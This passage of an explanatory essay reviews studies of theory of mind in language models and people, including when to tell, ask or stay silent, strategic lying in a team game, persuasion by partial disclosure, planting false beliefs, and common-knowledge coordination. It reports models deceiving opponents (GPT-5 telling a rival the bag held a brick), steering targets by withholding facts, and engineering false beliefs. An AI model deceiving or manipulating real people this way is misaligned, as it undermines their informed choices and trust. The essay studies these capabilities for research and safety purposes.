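| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6 | 38.4 | 27.7 |
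| Llama 3 70B | 71.8 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 73.3 | 10.4 | 12.7 |

Jung and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the step from perception to belief, but the scores for the two steps are not directly comparable. A model that is right about 95% of sentences would get a whole twelve-sentence story right only 54% of the time if its errors were independent. Llama 3 also did far worse with the correct list than without it, so the list must have been hard to use. The list repeated the whole story, including the move that Lucas missed.

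The researchers therefore tried a method called PercepToM, in which the model lists who perceived each sentence, a simple program deletes every sentence that Lucas missed, and the model answers from the rest. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 78% to 100% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 28% to 94% for Claude 3 Sonnet. For Llama 3 it fell from 80% to 74%, but it reached 98% when the researchers supplied the correct list for the deletion step. Llama 3's mistakes about who perceived what had evidently lowered its accuracy.

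With the correct list, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 38% when the unseen sentences were left in and 99% when they were removed. It mainly struggled to ignore a fact that it had read but Lucas didn't know. Deleting sentences solves this because Lucas's false belief was once true. Deletion would not help the tutor in the same way, because the student's rule for adding fractions was never correct and no sentence in the lesson states it.

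## Deciding when to tell a partner, ask or stay silent

Someone who saw Ella move the boots could tell Lucas where they are. But messages take time to write and read, and a colleague or program that reports everything soon becomes a nuisance. Whether to speak up depends on what the partner already knows or believes.

### What a message is worth

A helpful message raises the chance that the partner succeeds. Let V be the value of success, p₀ the partner's chance of success without the message, p₁ the chance with it, and c the cost of sending it. The sender should tell the partner if

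V × (p₁ − p₀) > c

Suppose that in the key scene with three boxes, finding the key is worth 1 and sending a message carries a penalty of 0.5. If the partner trusts the message and acts on it, p₁ is 1.

| Partner's state | Chance without the message | Rise | Gain after the cost | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Pass |
| False belief | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Tell |
| Guessing among three boxes | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.17 | Tell |
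| True belief without knowledge | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Pass |

A partner who is right by luck opens the same box as one who knows, so telling her gains nothing. Because she lacks knowledge, a knowledge-only predictor puts her chance of success at 1/3 and takes a needless penalty of 0.5 to tell her what she already believes. It also puts her chance at 1/3 when she has a false belief, but this mistake does no harm, because the predicted rise of 2/3 is enough to justify the message. With these numbers, tracking beliefs only helps to avoid needless messages. If the penalty for a message were 0.8, the knowledge-only predictor would stay silent while a partner with a false belief went to the wrong box. A facts-only predictor never tells anyone anything, because it predicts that everyone will succeed.

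Often the sender isn't sure whether the partner's view is out of date. If it is wrong with probability r, the message raises her chance of success by r, so the sender should tell her if r is greater than c/V, which here is one half. The same rule applies to asking, with r as the probability that the asker's own view is wrong.

The rise also depends on whether the message preserves enough information, whether the sender picks out the relevant evidence, and whether the recipient uses it correctly. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) treats these three separately. If a message would raise a guessing partner's chance to only 80%, the rise is 0.47, and staying silent is slightly better.

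Engineers have proposed similar rules for groups of programs. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), language agents estimate a message's value relative to its length, then send it in full, send a summary, send a few keywords or say nothing. *Reasoning-Native Agentic Communication for 6G* (2026) proposes that an agent withhold a message if its partner can already infer the content, even if the information is new. The bonobos also acted as the rule recommends when they pointed more for a partner who hadn't seen where the food was, regardless of how they represented his ignorance.

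### A game of asking and telling

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested how well language models decide whether to tell a partner something, ask or stay silent. In a text-based game, the model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Players put objects in a bag, a box or a basket and move them around. Anyone in the room sees everything that happens there, but a player outside learns only who enters and leaves.

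At the end of each scenario, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before the answer, the model can ask another player about a container, tell another player what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling deducts 0.5 points, and passing deducts nothing. The rules allow players to lie.

| Condition | When the model should pass | When it should ask or tell |
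|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | The model will answer, and it was in the room at the end | The model will answer, but it left while others stayed, so it should ask B |
| Teammate knowledge | B will answer, and was in the room at the end | B will answer, but the contents changed after B left |
| True or false belief | B will answer, and left but is still right | B will answer, but the contents changed after B left |
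| Teammate or opponent | An opponent will answer (lying also counts as correct) | The model or B will answer, and the other has information that the answerer lacks |

Ackerman counts players as knowing what is in a container only if they are still in the room at the end. A teammate who has left counts as having only a true belief, even if nobody has touched the object since, though in ordinary speech we would often say the teammate knows where it is.

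The study included 28 models released since May 2024. Each played 26 kinds of scenario ten times, with different objects and containers. Within a condition, a model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%.

Ten people also played each scenario once and did well in all four conditions. Ackerman recruited them through Slack channels about AI alignment and suspects they were more intelligent and attentive than most people. Their scores show that the scenarios are clear and that people can do the task, but we can't infer from ten such players how well people in general would do.

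### Needless telling

Ackerman reports that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance in any condition when they had to act without writing a reasoning trace. On choices that required considering what someone else knew or believed, the best recent models matched the human players. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for seven of the more capable models, all without reasoning.

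| Model | Self-knowledge | Teammate knowledge | True or false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 98 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 87 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 77 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 92 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 90 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60 | 83 | 58 |

Older models did not fail at everything. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table, scored 90% on teammate knowledge.

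Six of the seven models did much better on teammate knowledge than on distinguishing true beliefs from false ones. A predictor that tracked only knowledge, in Ackerman's strict sense, would have the same difficulty. It would pass when B was in the room and tell when B was outside, so it would waste a message on every teammate who had left but was still right. It would score 100% in one condition and 50% in the other. Only GPT-5.2 reliably avoided wasting messages this way.

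Six of the models nevertheless reported B's false belief correctly 99.7% of the time when Ackerman asked them what B thought was in the container. Like GPT-4o in the story about mouldy chips, they could identify a state of mind when asked but often didn't use it to choose an action. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, the seven models' average score on true and false beliefs rose from 64% to 97%. The same list didn't consistently help six of the seven weakest models, so choosing the right action must be a further skill beyond knowing someone's state of mind.

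With a reasoning trace, the best models were nearly perfect in every condition, and they improved most at withholding needless messages. In one scenario, C puts an orange in the bag, then B leaves, then C leaves. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 paid to tell B about the orange. With reasoning, it worked out that B had seen the orange go in, and stayed silent.

Ackerman also tested whether models lost track because the stories were long or because people's states of mind kept changing. Adding events that didn't change what anyone knew or believed had small and inconsistent effects on models without reasoning. In other scenarios, the number of events stayed the same but what people knew or believed changed more often. For example, objects moved so that B's belief became false and then true again. The models that had succeeded at tracking their teammate did worse in these scenarios. Ackerman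 takes this as suggestive evidence that they really were tracking states of mind, with something like a limited working memory.

The results fit that explanation, but a simpler rule could also contribute to them. A model that told B about any container whose contents had changed while B was away would also do worse when the original object came back. Models with reasoning were sensitive to both kinds of load, and Ackerman suggests that extra description gave them more chances to become confused as they reasoned.

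### Failing to notice one's own ignorance

No model without a reasoning trace did much better than chance on self-knowledge, and newer models did no better than older ones. Five of the seven in the table scored exactly 50%, the score they would get by always choosing to pass. They left a room while three other players were still in it, then acted as though nothing there could have changed.

But the payoffs make this result harder to interpret. A model that asks and gets a truthful answer always gets 0.5 points, while one that passes gets 1 point if the contents haven't changed. Asking is therefore better only if the contents are more likely than not to have changed, and the rules don't specify how likely that is. A model could know that its information might be out of date and still reasonably bet that nobody had touched the apple.

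A separate question avoids this problem because no points depend on the answer. Ackerman asked six models whether they knew for certain what the container currently held. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 95% when the question was about B. So the models had trouble recognising their own ignorance, even if some of their passes were defensible bets. When the list of players' states included the reminder "Things can happen while you are out of the room", six of the seven models in the table chose correctly every time.

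The reasoning traces suggest why models make this mistake. In one game, C put a brick in the basket and the model, DeepSeek-R1, left the room. The model quoted the rule that it would not hear about objects moved in its absence, but then concluded that nothing had been moved because the scenario didn't mention it. The text contained only what the player could observe, whereas the model's inference would be sensible for most stories, in which an all-seeing narrator would mention the move.

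Several recent models did as well as the human players on self-knowledge when they could reason first. Models that called themselves "I" tended to do better than those that called themselves "you", though models with the heaviest use of "I" often wrote repeatedly that they knew things. The pronoun may be a sign of taking the player's perspective rather than a cause of it, and DeepSeek-R1 also failed in a first-person trace.

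Models have some access to the limits of what they know. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found that recent models could, to a degree, use their own confidence about factual and reasoning questions to decide what to do. Ackerman cites evidence that children don't develop a similar ability until after the age of five. Even so, a model can be correctly confident that an apple went into a box and still overlook that someone may have removed it. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), rewarding models during training for judging their own accuracy made their expressions of uncertainty more faithful. That result doesn't show whether such training would also help them notice events they might have missed.

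### When a lie pays

The same calculation applies to deceiving an opponent, except that the aim is to lower the opponent's chance of success. Suppose denying the other team a point is worth as much as winning one. If C has left the room but is still right about what is in the bag, a lie that C believes lowers C's chance from 1 to 0, which is worth more than the 0.5 points the team gives up to send it. If C is already wrong, a lie gains nothing. If C is guessing among three objects, a lie gains at most 1/3 of a point, which is less than 0.5. C may also distrust a message from the other team, so even when C is right, lying is worthwhile only if C is more likely than not to believe the lie.

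An agent using a knowledge-only predictor can't identify the right moment to lie. The predictor records only that C lacks knowledge and puts C's chance at 1/3 whether C is right or wrong, so the agent never lies. Tracking beliefs avoided needless messages to a teammate, but here the agent can't make the profitable move without it.

*Understanding Large Language Models* explains that deceiving someone on purpose means making that person's false belief a step in one's own plan. Wimmer and Perner had already made a related point about children. The paper cites Hagendorff (2024), who found that GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an earlier GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios.

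In Ackerman's game, models lied more often when they could reason first. Some of these lies were pointless because the opponent was already wrong, but reasoning also made models much better at lying when it would help and passing when it wouldn't. In one example, an opponent, C, had left correctly believing that the bag held an apple. A GPT-5 chat model passed when it had to act at once. When it could write out its reasoning, it noticed that C would answer correctly, and told C that the bag held a brick.

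Without reasoning, the seven capable models averaged only 15% on this measure of strategic deception, and giving them the list of everyone's states raised that only to 29%. Tracking what C believed was therefore only part of their difficulty. Ackerman suggests that lying takes extra steps of inference, since a model also has to realise that a false message could help its team.

The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the study lied less than the companies' earlier ones. Ackerman thinks this may be due to how the companies train their models' character. The rules said that players didn't have to tell the truth, so lying was allowed, like bluffing in poker, and is weak evidence about whether a model would deceive a user.

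### Persuading a target by telling it only part of the truth

A persuader can also change someone's decision without lying. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals on a subject such as AI policy. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, for example development speed, safety and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target does not know four of them.

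The researchers chose the effects so that the target will choose proposal C if the persuader says nothing and B if the persuader tells it everything. It will choose A, the persuader's favourite, only if it learns two particular facts and not the others.

The target was a simple bot that always chose the best proposal given its assigned preferences and the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and it accepted whatever the persuader told it as true. The persuader could see the bot's information and preferences in the revealed condition but had to ask about them in the hidden condition.

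The 124 human participants succeeded in 22% of games in the revealed condition and 29% in the hidden one. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, succeeded in 78% of the revealed games, but in the hidden condition it did not reliably beat the 10% expected by chance. People asked about everything the bot knew and wanted in about 40% of games, whereas no model did so in more than 23%. On its first turn, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, while people disclosed 0.5. It told too much and asked too little, both mistakes also seen in Ackerman's game.

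Further tests, with only 20 games each, support this explanation. Telling o1-preview that it could ask about the target's preferences didn't improve its success rate. Showing it a complete successful game raised the rate to 60%, and making it choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn raised the rate to 80%. The model could evidently use the answers to its questions once the example or the explicit choice led it to ask them.

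Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then replaced the bot with people. The researchers assigned preferences to some of these people, while the others acted on their own preferences. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | People, revealed | People, hidden | o3, revealed | o3, hidden |
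|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 22 | 29 | 65 | 6 |
| People with assigned preferences | 35 | 34 | 66 | 51 |
| People with their own preferences | 54 | 37 | 94 | 43 |

Against the bot, o3 again failed when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. Against people with assigned preferences, it succeeded in about half of the hidden games, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Its messages from those games would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

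The human targets were not necessarily easy to fool. With assigned preferences, they almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the one the bot would have chosen from the same information, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. They also volunteered what they wanted to know, so o3 didn't need to ask, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could pick the one the persuader favoured. People acting on their own preferences might also change what they cared about.

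The numbers for human targets are less reliable than those for the bot. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the stated preferences. The 94% figure comes from 18 games. The advantage of o3 over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without the kind of theory of mind needed to plan changes to someone's beliefs. They acknowledge that o3's failures with the bot might also come from limited planning or working memory, or from the bot being unusually uncooperative. Either way, a model's success at persuading people is poor evidence that it has worked out what they think.

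### Arranging what someone will believe

A planner can also change people's beliefs without saying anything, by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the usual false-belief task. Models were given a list of goals. In one example, Olivia should believe the laptop is in the break room while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The models could move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change an object's settings.

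To give Olivia this false belief, the model has to let her see the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception. Keeping her away from the laptop throughout would only leave her ignorant of where it is, without a false belief about it. The model has to choose what she wrongly believes, so it needs to track her beliefs as well as what she knows.

The 600 tasks used five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, and some involved beliefs about other people's beliefs. A model passed a task only if it achieved all the goals at once. Forty people, after passing two practice tasks, each did 15 of the tasks by dragging figures around a screen. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. The figures for true beliefs are calculated from the variances that Slater and colleagues report. The last column gives scores on ordinary questions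 about stories in which the same false-belief goals had been met.

| Participant | Creating only true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Answering questions about false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89 | 55 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 34 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86 | 0 | 7 |

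The two Haiku models were almost as good as people at getting characters to believe the truth, but together they passed only one of 880 attempts at tasks involving a false belief. A planner can often give everyone true beliefs by letting them all watch, without tracking their beliefs separately from the facts, but that doesn't work when someone has to end up with a false belief.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions about false beliefs, but it could create them in only about a third of tasks. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but it created false beliefs in 74 tasks where it had failed the matching questions. A model's score on written questions is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it can create false beliefs.

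GPT-5 beat the human participants at creating false beliefs, though its performance varied more from one setting to another. Every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues regard as a good sign for safety. But the gap was only about 8 points for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, so it may not offer much protection as models improve. The characters also went wherever the model sent them, whereas a real person might refuse to leave the room or come back early and see the laptop being moved.

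## Coordination and knowledge about knowledge

An agent deciding whether to send a message or move a laptop out of sight needs to consider only what the other agent knows or believes. When two agents must act together, each one's best move also depends on what the other will do. They can both know all the relevant facts and still fail to coordinate if neither can count on the other knowing them.

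The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all arrive at class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each might think she is the only one who knows. If one of them tells the class that the instructor will be late again, each student also knows that the others know, knows that they know she knows, and so on without end.

### "Everyone knows" and common knowledge

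Let Kᵢ(A) stand for the situations in which agent i knows A. Everyone knows A in the situations where each of the n agents knows it:

E(A) = K₁(A) ∩ K₂(A) ∩ … ∩ Kₙ(A)

The sign ∩ means "and". Applying E again gives E²(A), the situations in which everyone knows that everyone knows A. Common knowledge requires every level at once:

C(A) = E(A) ∩ E²(A) ∩ E³(A) ∩ …

The higher levels can matter even when everyone already knows the fact. Suppose Cathy and Mark are the only two people at a barbecue with sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so everyone knows that somebody is messy. But Cathy doesn't know that Mark knows this, because if her own face were clean, he would see no messy faces. The cook then announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy people wipe their faces. At the first ring, nobody moves. Cathy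 reasons that if she were clean, Mark would have realised that the cook meant him and wiped his face. Mark reasons the same way about her, and at the second ring they both wipe their faces. They already knew that somebody was messy, but they each learned from the announcement that the other knew it too.

Nobody can think through infinitely many levels, so David Lewis and Robert Aumann each described common knowledge in a finite way. In his 1969 book *Convention*, Lewis started from a public event, such as an announcement, that gives everyone reason to believe that it happened, that everyone else has reason to believe it happened, and that a proposition A is true. If the agents also know that they share background information and reason alike, each could infer all the higher levels if necessary.

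Aumann's 1976 definition of common knowledge uses a set of situations. The set starts with the actual situation, then repeatedly adds every situation that some agent can't distinguish from one already in the set, until there are no more to add. A statement A is common knowledge if it is true in every situation in the set. If A is false in even one of them, it is not common knowledge, however many steps it took to reach that situation.

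### Two generals and a messenger

Two allied generals are camped north and south of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. The northern general sends a messenger to say "I will attack at dawn", but the enemy may catch the messenger.

If the messenger gets through, both generals know the plan. But the northern general doesn't know that the message arrived, so he can't be sure the southern general will attack. The southern general sends a confirmation. If it arrives, the northern general knows that the southern general knows the plan, but the southern general can't tell whether his confirmation arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, and the general who sent the last one never knows whether it arrived.

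No number of messages solves this if the generals insist on certainty. If a rule sometimes has both generals attack and never has one attack alone, there is a smallest number of delivered messages after which both attack. Suppose that number is above zero. The general who sent the last message would have seen the same things if it had been lost, so he would still have attacked. Since the rule never has him attack alone, the other general would also have attacked without receiving that message. Both would then have attacked after one fewer message, which contradicts the number being the smallest. The only safe rules are therefore to attack without needing any message, or never to attack.

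Real generals would presumably accept some risk. Let M be each general's gain if both attack, L his loss if he attacks alone, and p the probability he gives to the other attacking. If staying in camp is worth nothing, attacking pays when

p × M − (1 − p) × L ≥ 0, or p ≥ L / (M + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, each general should attack if he thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that the other will attack.

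### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that accepting some risk needn't help, even though a general who has received many confirmations should be very confident. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) set out the argument in *Rubinstein's Proof* with two players called Lizzi and Joanna.

With probability 0.51, both players should choose A. With probability 0.49, they would do better by choosing B together, which earns each of them 2. Choosing B alone loses 4, and choosing A in this situation earns nothing. A player should therefore choose B here only if the probability that the other does too is at least 4/6, or 2/3 again.

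Only Lizzi sees which situation they are in. If the situation favours B, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost, say 1%. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer sent, and chooses.

The argument works upwards from zero:

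1. If Lizzi's computer sent nothing, the situation favours A, so she chooses A.
2. If Joanna received nothing, either Lizzi sent nothing or her message was lost. With ε at 1%, the chance that Lizzi sent nothing is about 99%, so Joanna chooses A.
3. If Lizzi's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message was lost or the reply was. The message had to survive before a reply could go missing, so a lost message is slightly more likely, at 50.25%. In that case Joanna received nothing and chooses A. The chance that she chooses B is therefore below one half, well short of 2/3, and Lizzi chooses A.
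4. If Joanna received one message and heard nothing after her reply, she is in the same position with respect to Lizzi, so she also chooses A. The reasoning continues in this way for any number of messages.

When the situation favours B, at least 100 messages in a row arrive more than a third of the time. Both players then know that B is better, know that the other knows, and so on for many levels. They still choose A, just as they would if no message had been sent. More messages don't help them coordinate on B, because a player waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that her own last message was lost than that the reply was.

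The automatic replies cause the trouble. If Joanna's computer never replied, Lizzi would think there was a 99% chance that her one message had arrived, and both could reasonably choose B. When both players expect replies, a player who gets none has reason to doubt that their last message arrived, and every exchange ends without a reply.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If choosing B alone lost only 1 while choosing B together still earned 2, the threshold would be 1/3, and the argument would fail at the third step. Both players could then choose B after a single delivered message. The result also requires each player to expect the other to follow the same reasoning, however many steps it takes. After a hundred confirmations, a player who doubted that her partner would reason this way might well choose B.

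### Acting on belief

Each general needs only a strong enough belief that the other will attack, not knowledge of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's analysis was about belief. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people share need not be knowledge, or even true.

The formal difference between knowledge and belief is factivity, the rule that A is true wherever Kᵢ(A) is. Without this rule, the same definitions describe common belief, which can be false. Two friends may both believe that a café is open, each believe that the other believes it, and so on, and then meet outside its locked door. Their shared belief helped them find each other, but they can't get coffee there.

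Acting on a belief about what a partner knows is also riskier than acting on knowledge, because the belief may be false. The southern general must know the plan for the northern general to know that he does. But the northern general can believe it even if the message never reached the southern general, and may then attack alone.

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposes a weaker condition that allows for such doubts. A fact is common p-belief if each person thinks it at least p likely to be true, each thinks it at least p likely that all the others think so too, and so on for every further level. The paper also gives a test that avoids checking infinitely many levels. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and,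 whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least p.

Suppose the king sends each general the order to attack, and each copy independently has a 90% chance of arriving. A general who gets his copy believes with probability 0.9 that the other general got one too, so the event "both copies arrived" is 0.9-evident. Since 0.9 is above 2/3, each general can attack on receiving the order if he expects the other to do the same. They then attack together 81% of the time, although neither ever knows that the other received the order.

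*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* gets a similar result by adding a mediator to Rubinstein's game. The players can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, and the limit depends on the payoffs. In the example with the king, each copy can fail up to a third of the time. But in Rubinstein's original game, no event that shows B to be better is p-evident for any p of one half or more, because at the lowest number of messages that such an event includes, one player thinks the exchange more likely stopped a message earlier.

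A little doubt at every level also makes little difference to Aumann's result on disagreement. He showed that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates of how likely an event is are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Monderer and Samet found that if the estimates are only common p-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1993), in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this bound to 1 − p, so with p at 0.95 the estimates can differ by at most five percentage points.

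For a group of programs, this favours sending everyone one reliable message rather than using a long chain of confirmations. Meetings of only part of the group may not be enough, since *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's problem persists with more than two players if they meet publicly but never all at once.

### What people do with shared knowledge

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues tested how people handle these levels. Participants played a butcher or a baker, who could each work alone for a small, certain profit or try to earn more by selling hot dogs in buns together. Working together paid only if the day's hot dog price was high enough and both players chose it. The table's conditions come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, and its results are the approximate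 ones Kyle Thomas gave in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015).

| How the baker learns the price | What the baker knows about the butcher | Share choosing to work together |
|---|---|---|
| A messenger tells only the baker | Nothing that suggests he knows the price | 15% |
| A messenger tells both, but the butcher doesn't learn that the baker knows | He knows the price | 50% |
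| A messenger tells both, and tells the butcher that the baker will know | He knows the price and knows that the baker knows it | 50% |
| A loudspeaker announces it | He heard it too, and each knows that the other heard | 85% |

The Association for Psychological Science gives slightly lower figures, about 10% for private knowledge and just under half for both kinds of shared knowledge.

The reasoning from the electronic mail game would lead bakers to work alone in the first three conditions. In the second, the butcher is like someone who heard the price privately, so he will probably work alone, and the baker should too. In the third, the butcher is in the same position as the baker in the second, so he should work alone, and so should the baker. Yet about half of the participants tried to work together in both the second and third conditions. They seem to have been encouraged because their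 partner knew the price, without fully working out what the partner would expect them to do.

Thomas and his colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that allows them to coordinate. But a loudspeaker is also much easier to understand than a series of messages about messages, which might explain the result. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) point out in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that a public event might also prompt people to coordinate directly, without thinking about what anyone knows, just as the full moon prompts corals to release their eggs and sperm at the same time.

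They therefore asked people what the characters in three short stories would believe about each other. In the public version of one story, Edward and his neighbour Sally are talking in their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another version, Sally hears about the crash by phone from her roommate, who mentions that Edward saw it. Each of the 60 participants read all three stories, but only one in its public version. Averaged over the stories, participants were 87.7% certain after a public event that Edward was thinking it had happened, 76.2% certain he was thinking that Sally knew he was aware of it, and 72.5% certain of a thought with six levels.

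The researchers also showed participants a thought with eighteen levels, which nobody could follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. Across the three stories, 63.3% of participants said yes when the event was public, compared with 23.3% when one character had learned of it without the other knowing. In a second study with videos, the figures were 89.5% for a public event and 17.5% when each character had seen the event without knowing that the other had. People can evidently infer deep shared knowledge from a public event without working through each level.

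Participants also made the opposite mistake in the second study, giving ratings of about 30% to 35% to beliefs with several levels even when neither character knew that the other had seen anything. This may help explain why half of the bakers tried to cooperate based on a messenger's report. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when designing this study, assuming that a character knew more about the other's knowledge than the scene allowed, until the third researcher noticed.

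### Choosing the same word

The generals must decide whether to risk a single plan, but other agents must settle on one of several equally good plans without talking. Thomas Schelling's example is a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go wherever the other will go, so neither can decide by personal preference alone. If both love cappuccino, and this is common knowledge between them, they may both head for the coffee bar, which is then a focal point, an option that each expects the other to choose.

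*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test for language models, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. Two copies of the same model play, each with a different profession. They see the same four words in random order and win if they pick the same one. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose among "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". What the players know about each other varies.

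| Condition | What the players know | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession | Stitches |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but not the other way round | Scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle |

In the symmetric condition, the players have no reason to favour the tailor's word over the surgeon's, so "fabric" and "scalpel" are both risky. "Stitches" fits both professions, and both players can see that it does.

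In the asymmetric condition, the surgeon has no reason to choose "fabric" and doesn't know that "stitches" also suits her partner. But she knows that he knows she is a surgeon, so she can expect him to choose her most typical word. The tailor has to ignore his own profession because the surgeon doesn't know he is a tailor.

In the zero-knowledge condition, a word that stands out to the tailor or the surgeon because of their profession means nothing special to their partner. Each should therefore look for a word that would stand out to anyone, which Rocca and colleagues expect to be the common word with no connection to either profession.

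Nobody in the game has a false belief, so a player only has to track who knows what. But monkeys seem to form no expectation about an ignorant partner, and a player like that would have no basis for its decision in the zero-knowledge condition.

The researchers ran ten such scenarios in each condition with three sets of instructions. In one set they asked the model only for a word, in another they asked it to think step by step, and in the third they asked it to think about what each player knew about the other. This gave 90 games per model and 1,260 across all 14 models. Ten of the models came from Google, and the other four were mid-sized open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 14B. The table shows how often pairs agreed on the expected word.

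| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Nearly 100% | Under 50% |
| Asymmetric | Nearly 100% | About 20–30% |
| Zero knowledge | Struggled unless told to consider what each player knew | About 10–30% with that instruction, close to zero without it |

In the asymmetric condition, the informed player usually caused the failure by choosing his own word or the shared one. The tailor's choice is a better test than the surgeon's of whether a model allows for a partner's ignorance, because a surgeon who thinks only of her own profession chooses "scalpel" anyway. In nearly every failed game in the zero-knowledge condition, at least one player chose the word for its own profession. In one game, a carpenter chose "sawdust" because an unknown partner "might use the same logic", but a pianist using that logic would have chosen "crescendo".

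Asking models to reason first reduced matches on unexpected words, but it increased matches on the expected word only in the most capable models. When weaker models wrote about their partner's knowledge, they often contradicted what the instructions said. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently avoided this.

### Reading the errors

Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the reasoning from failed games and label the mistakes. In the asymmetric condition, the most common mistakes were about what the partner knew, and models were seldom wrong about what they knew themselves. In the zero-knowledge condition, models that made such mistakes often also assumed that their own word would stand out to everyone. In the symmetric condition, models sometimes invented goals, such as being original.

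The researchers also found many cases in which a model correctly described what both players knew but the pair still failed to match. They see this as a weakness in acting on knowledge about others, like GPT-4o's failure to use what it had said about Mary and the mouldy chips. But a match depends on both players. If a tailor reasoned perfectly and chose "scalpel" but the surgeon chose "stitches", the tailor's reasoning would still count among the failures. The analysis would need to identify which player made the wrong choice.

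Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the study's scenarios, provided labels and also played the game. The expected answers therefore reflect its own idea of which word is most typical of a surgeon, which may have helped it as a player. The researchers say that its labels looked reliable when they inspected them, but they didn't measure agreement with human readers. They also call the study a pilot. Each combination of model, condition and instructions has only ten games, so a score of 30% means three matches, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Two of the ten scenarios are nearly the same, since both have a tailor, a surgeon and almost identical words.

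The scoring is also open to dispute, because the players win whenever they choose the same word, even if it isn't the expected one. Two copies that always picked the first word in alphabetical order would win all 90 games without considering each other's knowledge. They would choose the expected word in one of the ten symmetric scenarios, three of the asymmetric ones and six of the zero-knowledge ones. Judged by expected words, this rule would do about as well as most of the models in the asymmetric condition and much better than most in the zero-knowledge condition.

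The expected word in the zero-knowledge condition is particularly doubtful. One model chose "bicycle" as the odd one out after noticing that "fabric" and "scalpel" each go with "stitches". But the same links make "stitches" stand out as the only word that pairs with two others, and a player can see this without knowing anyone's profession. This doesn't excuse most of the failures, since a player who chose the word for its own profession picked badly whether the better choice was "bicycle" or "stitches".

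Rocca and colleagues also say that who knows whose profession is common knowledge, but the instructions state only the first few levels. In the asymmetric condition, they tell the tailor that the surgeon knows he knows her profession, but they don't tell the surgeon that he has learned this. If she suspected he hadn't, she might expect him to prepare for a surgeon who thinks her profession is secret, and therefore choose "bicycle". People would probably ignore this possibility, as they do when they treat a public event as known to everyone, but a model that reasons at length might not.

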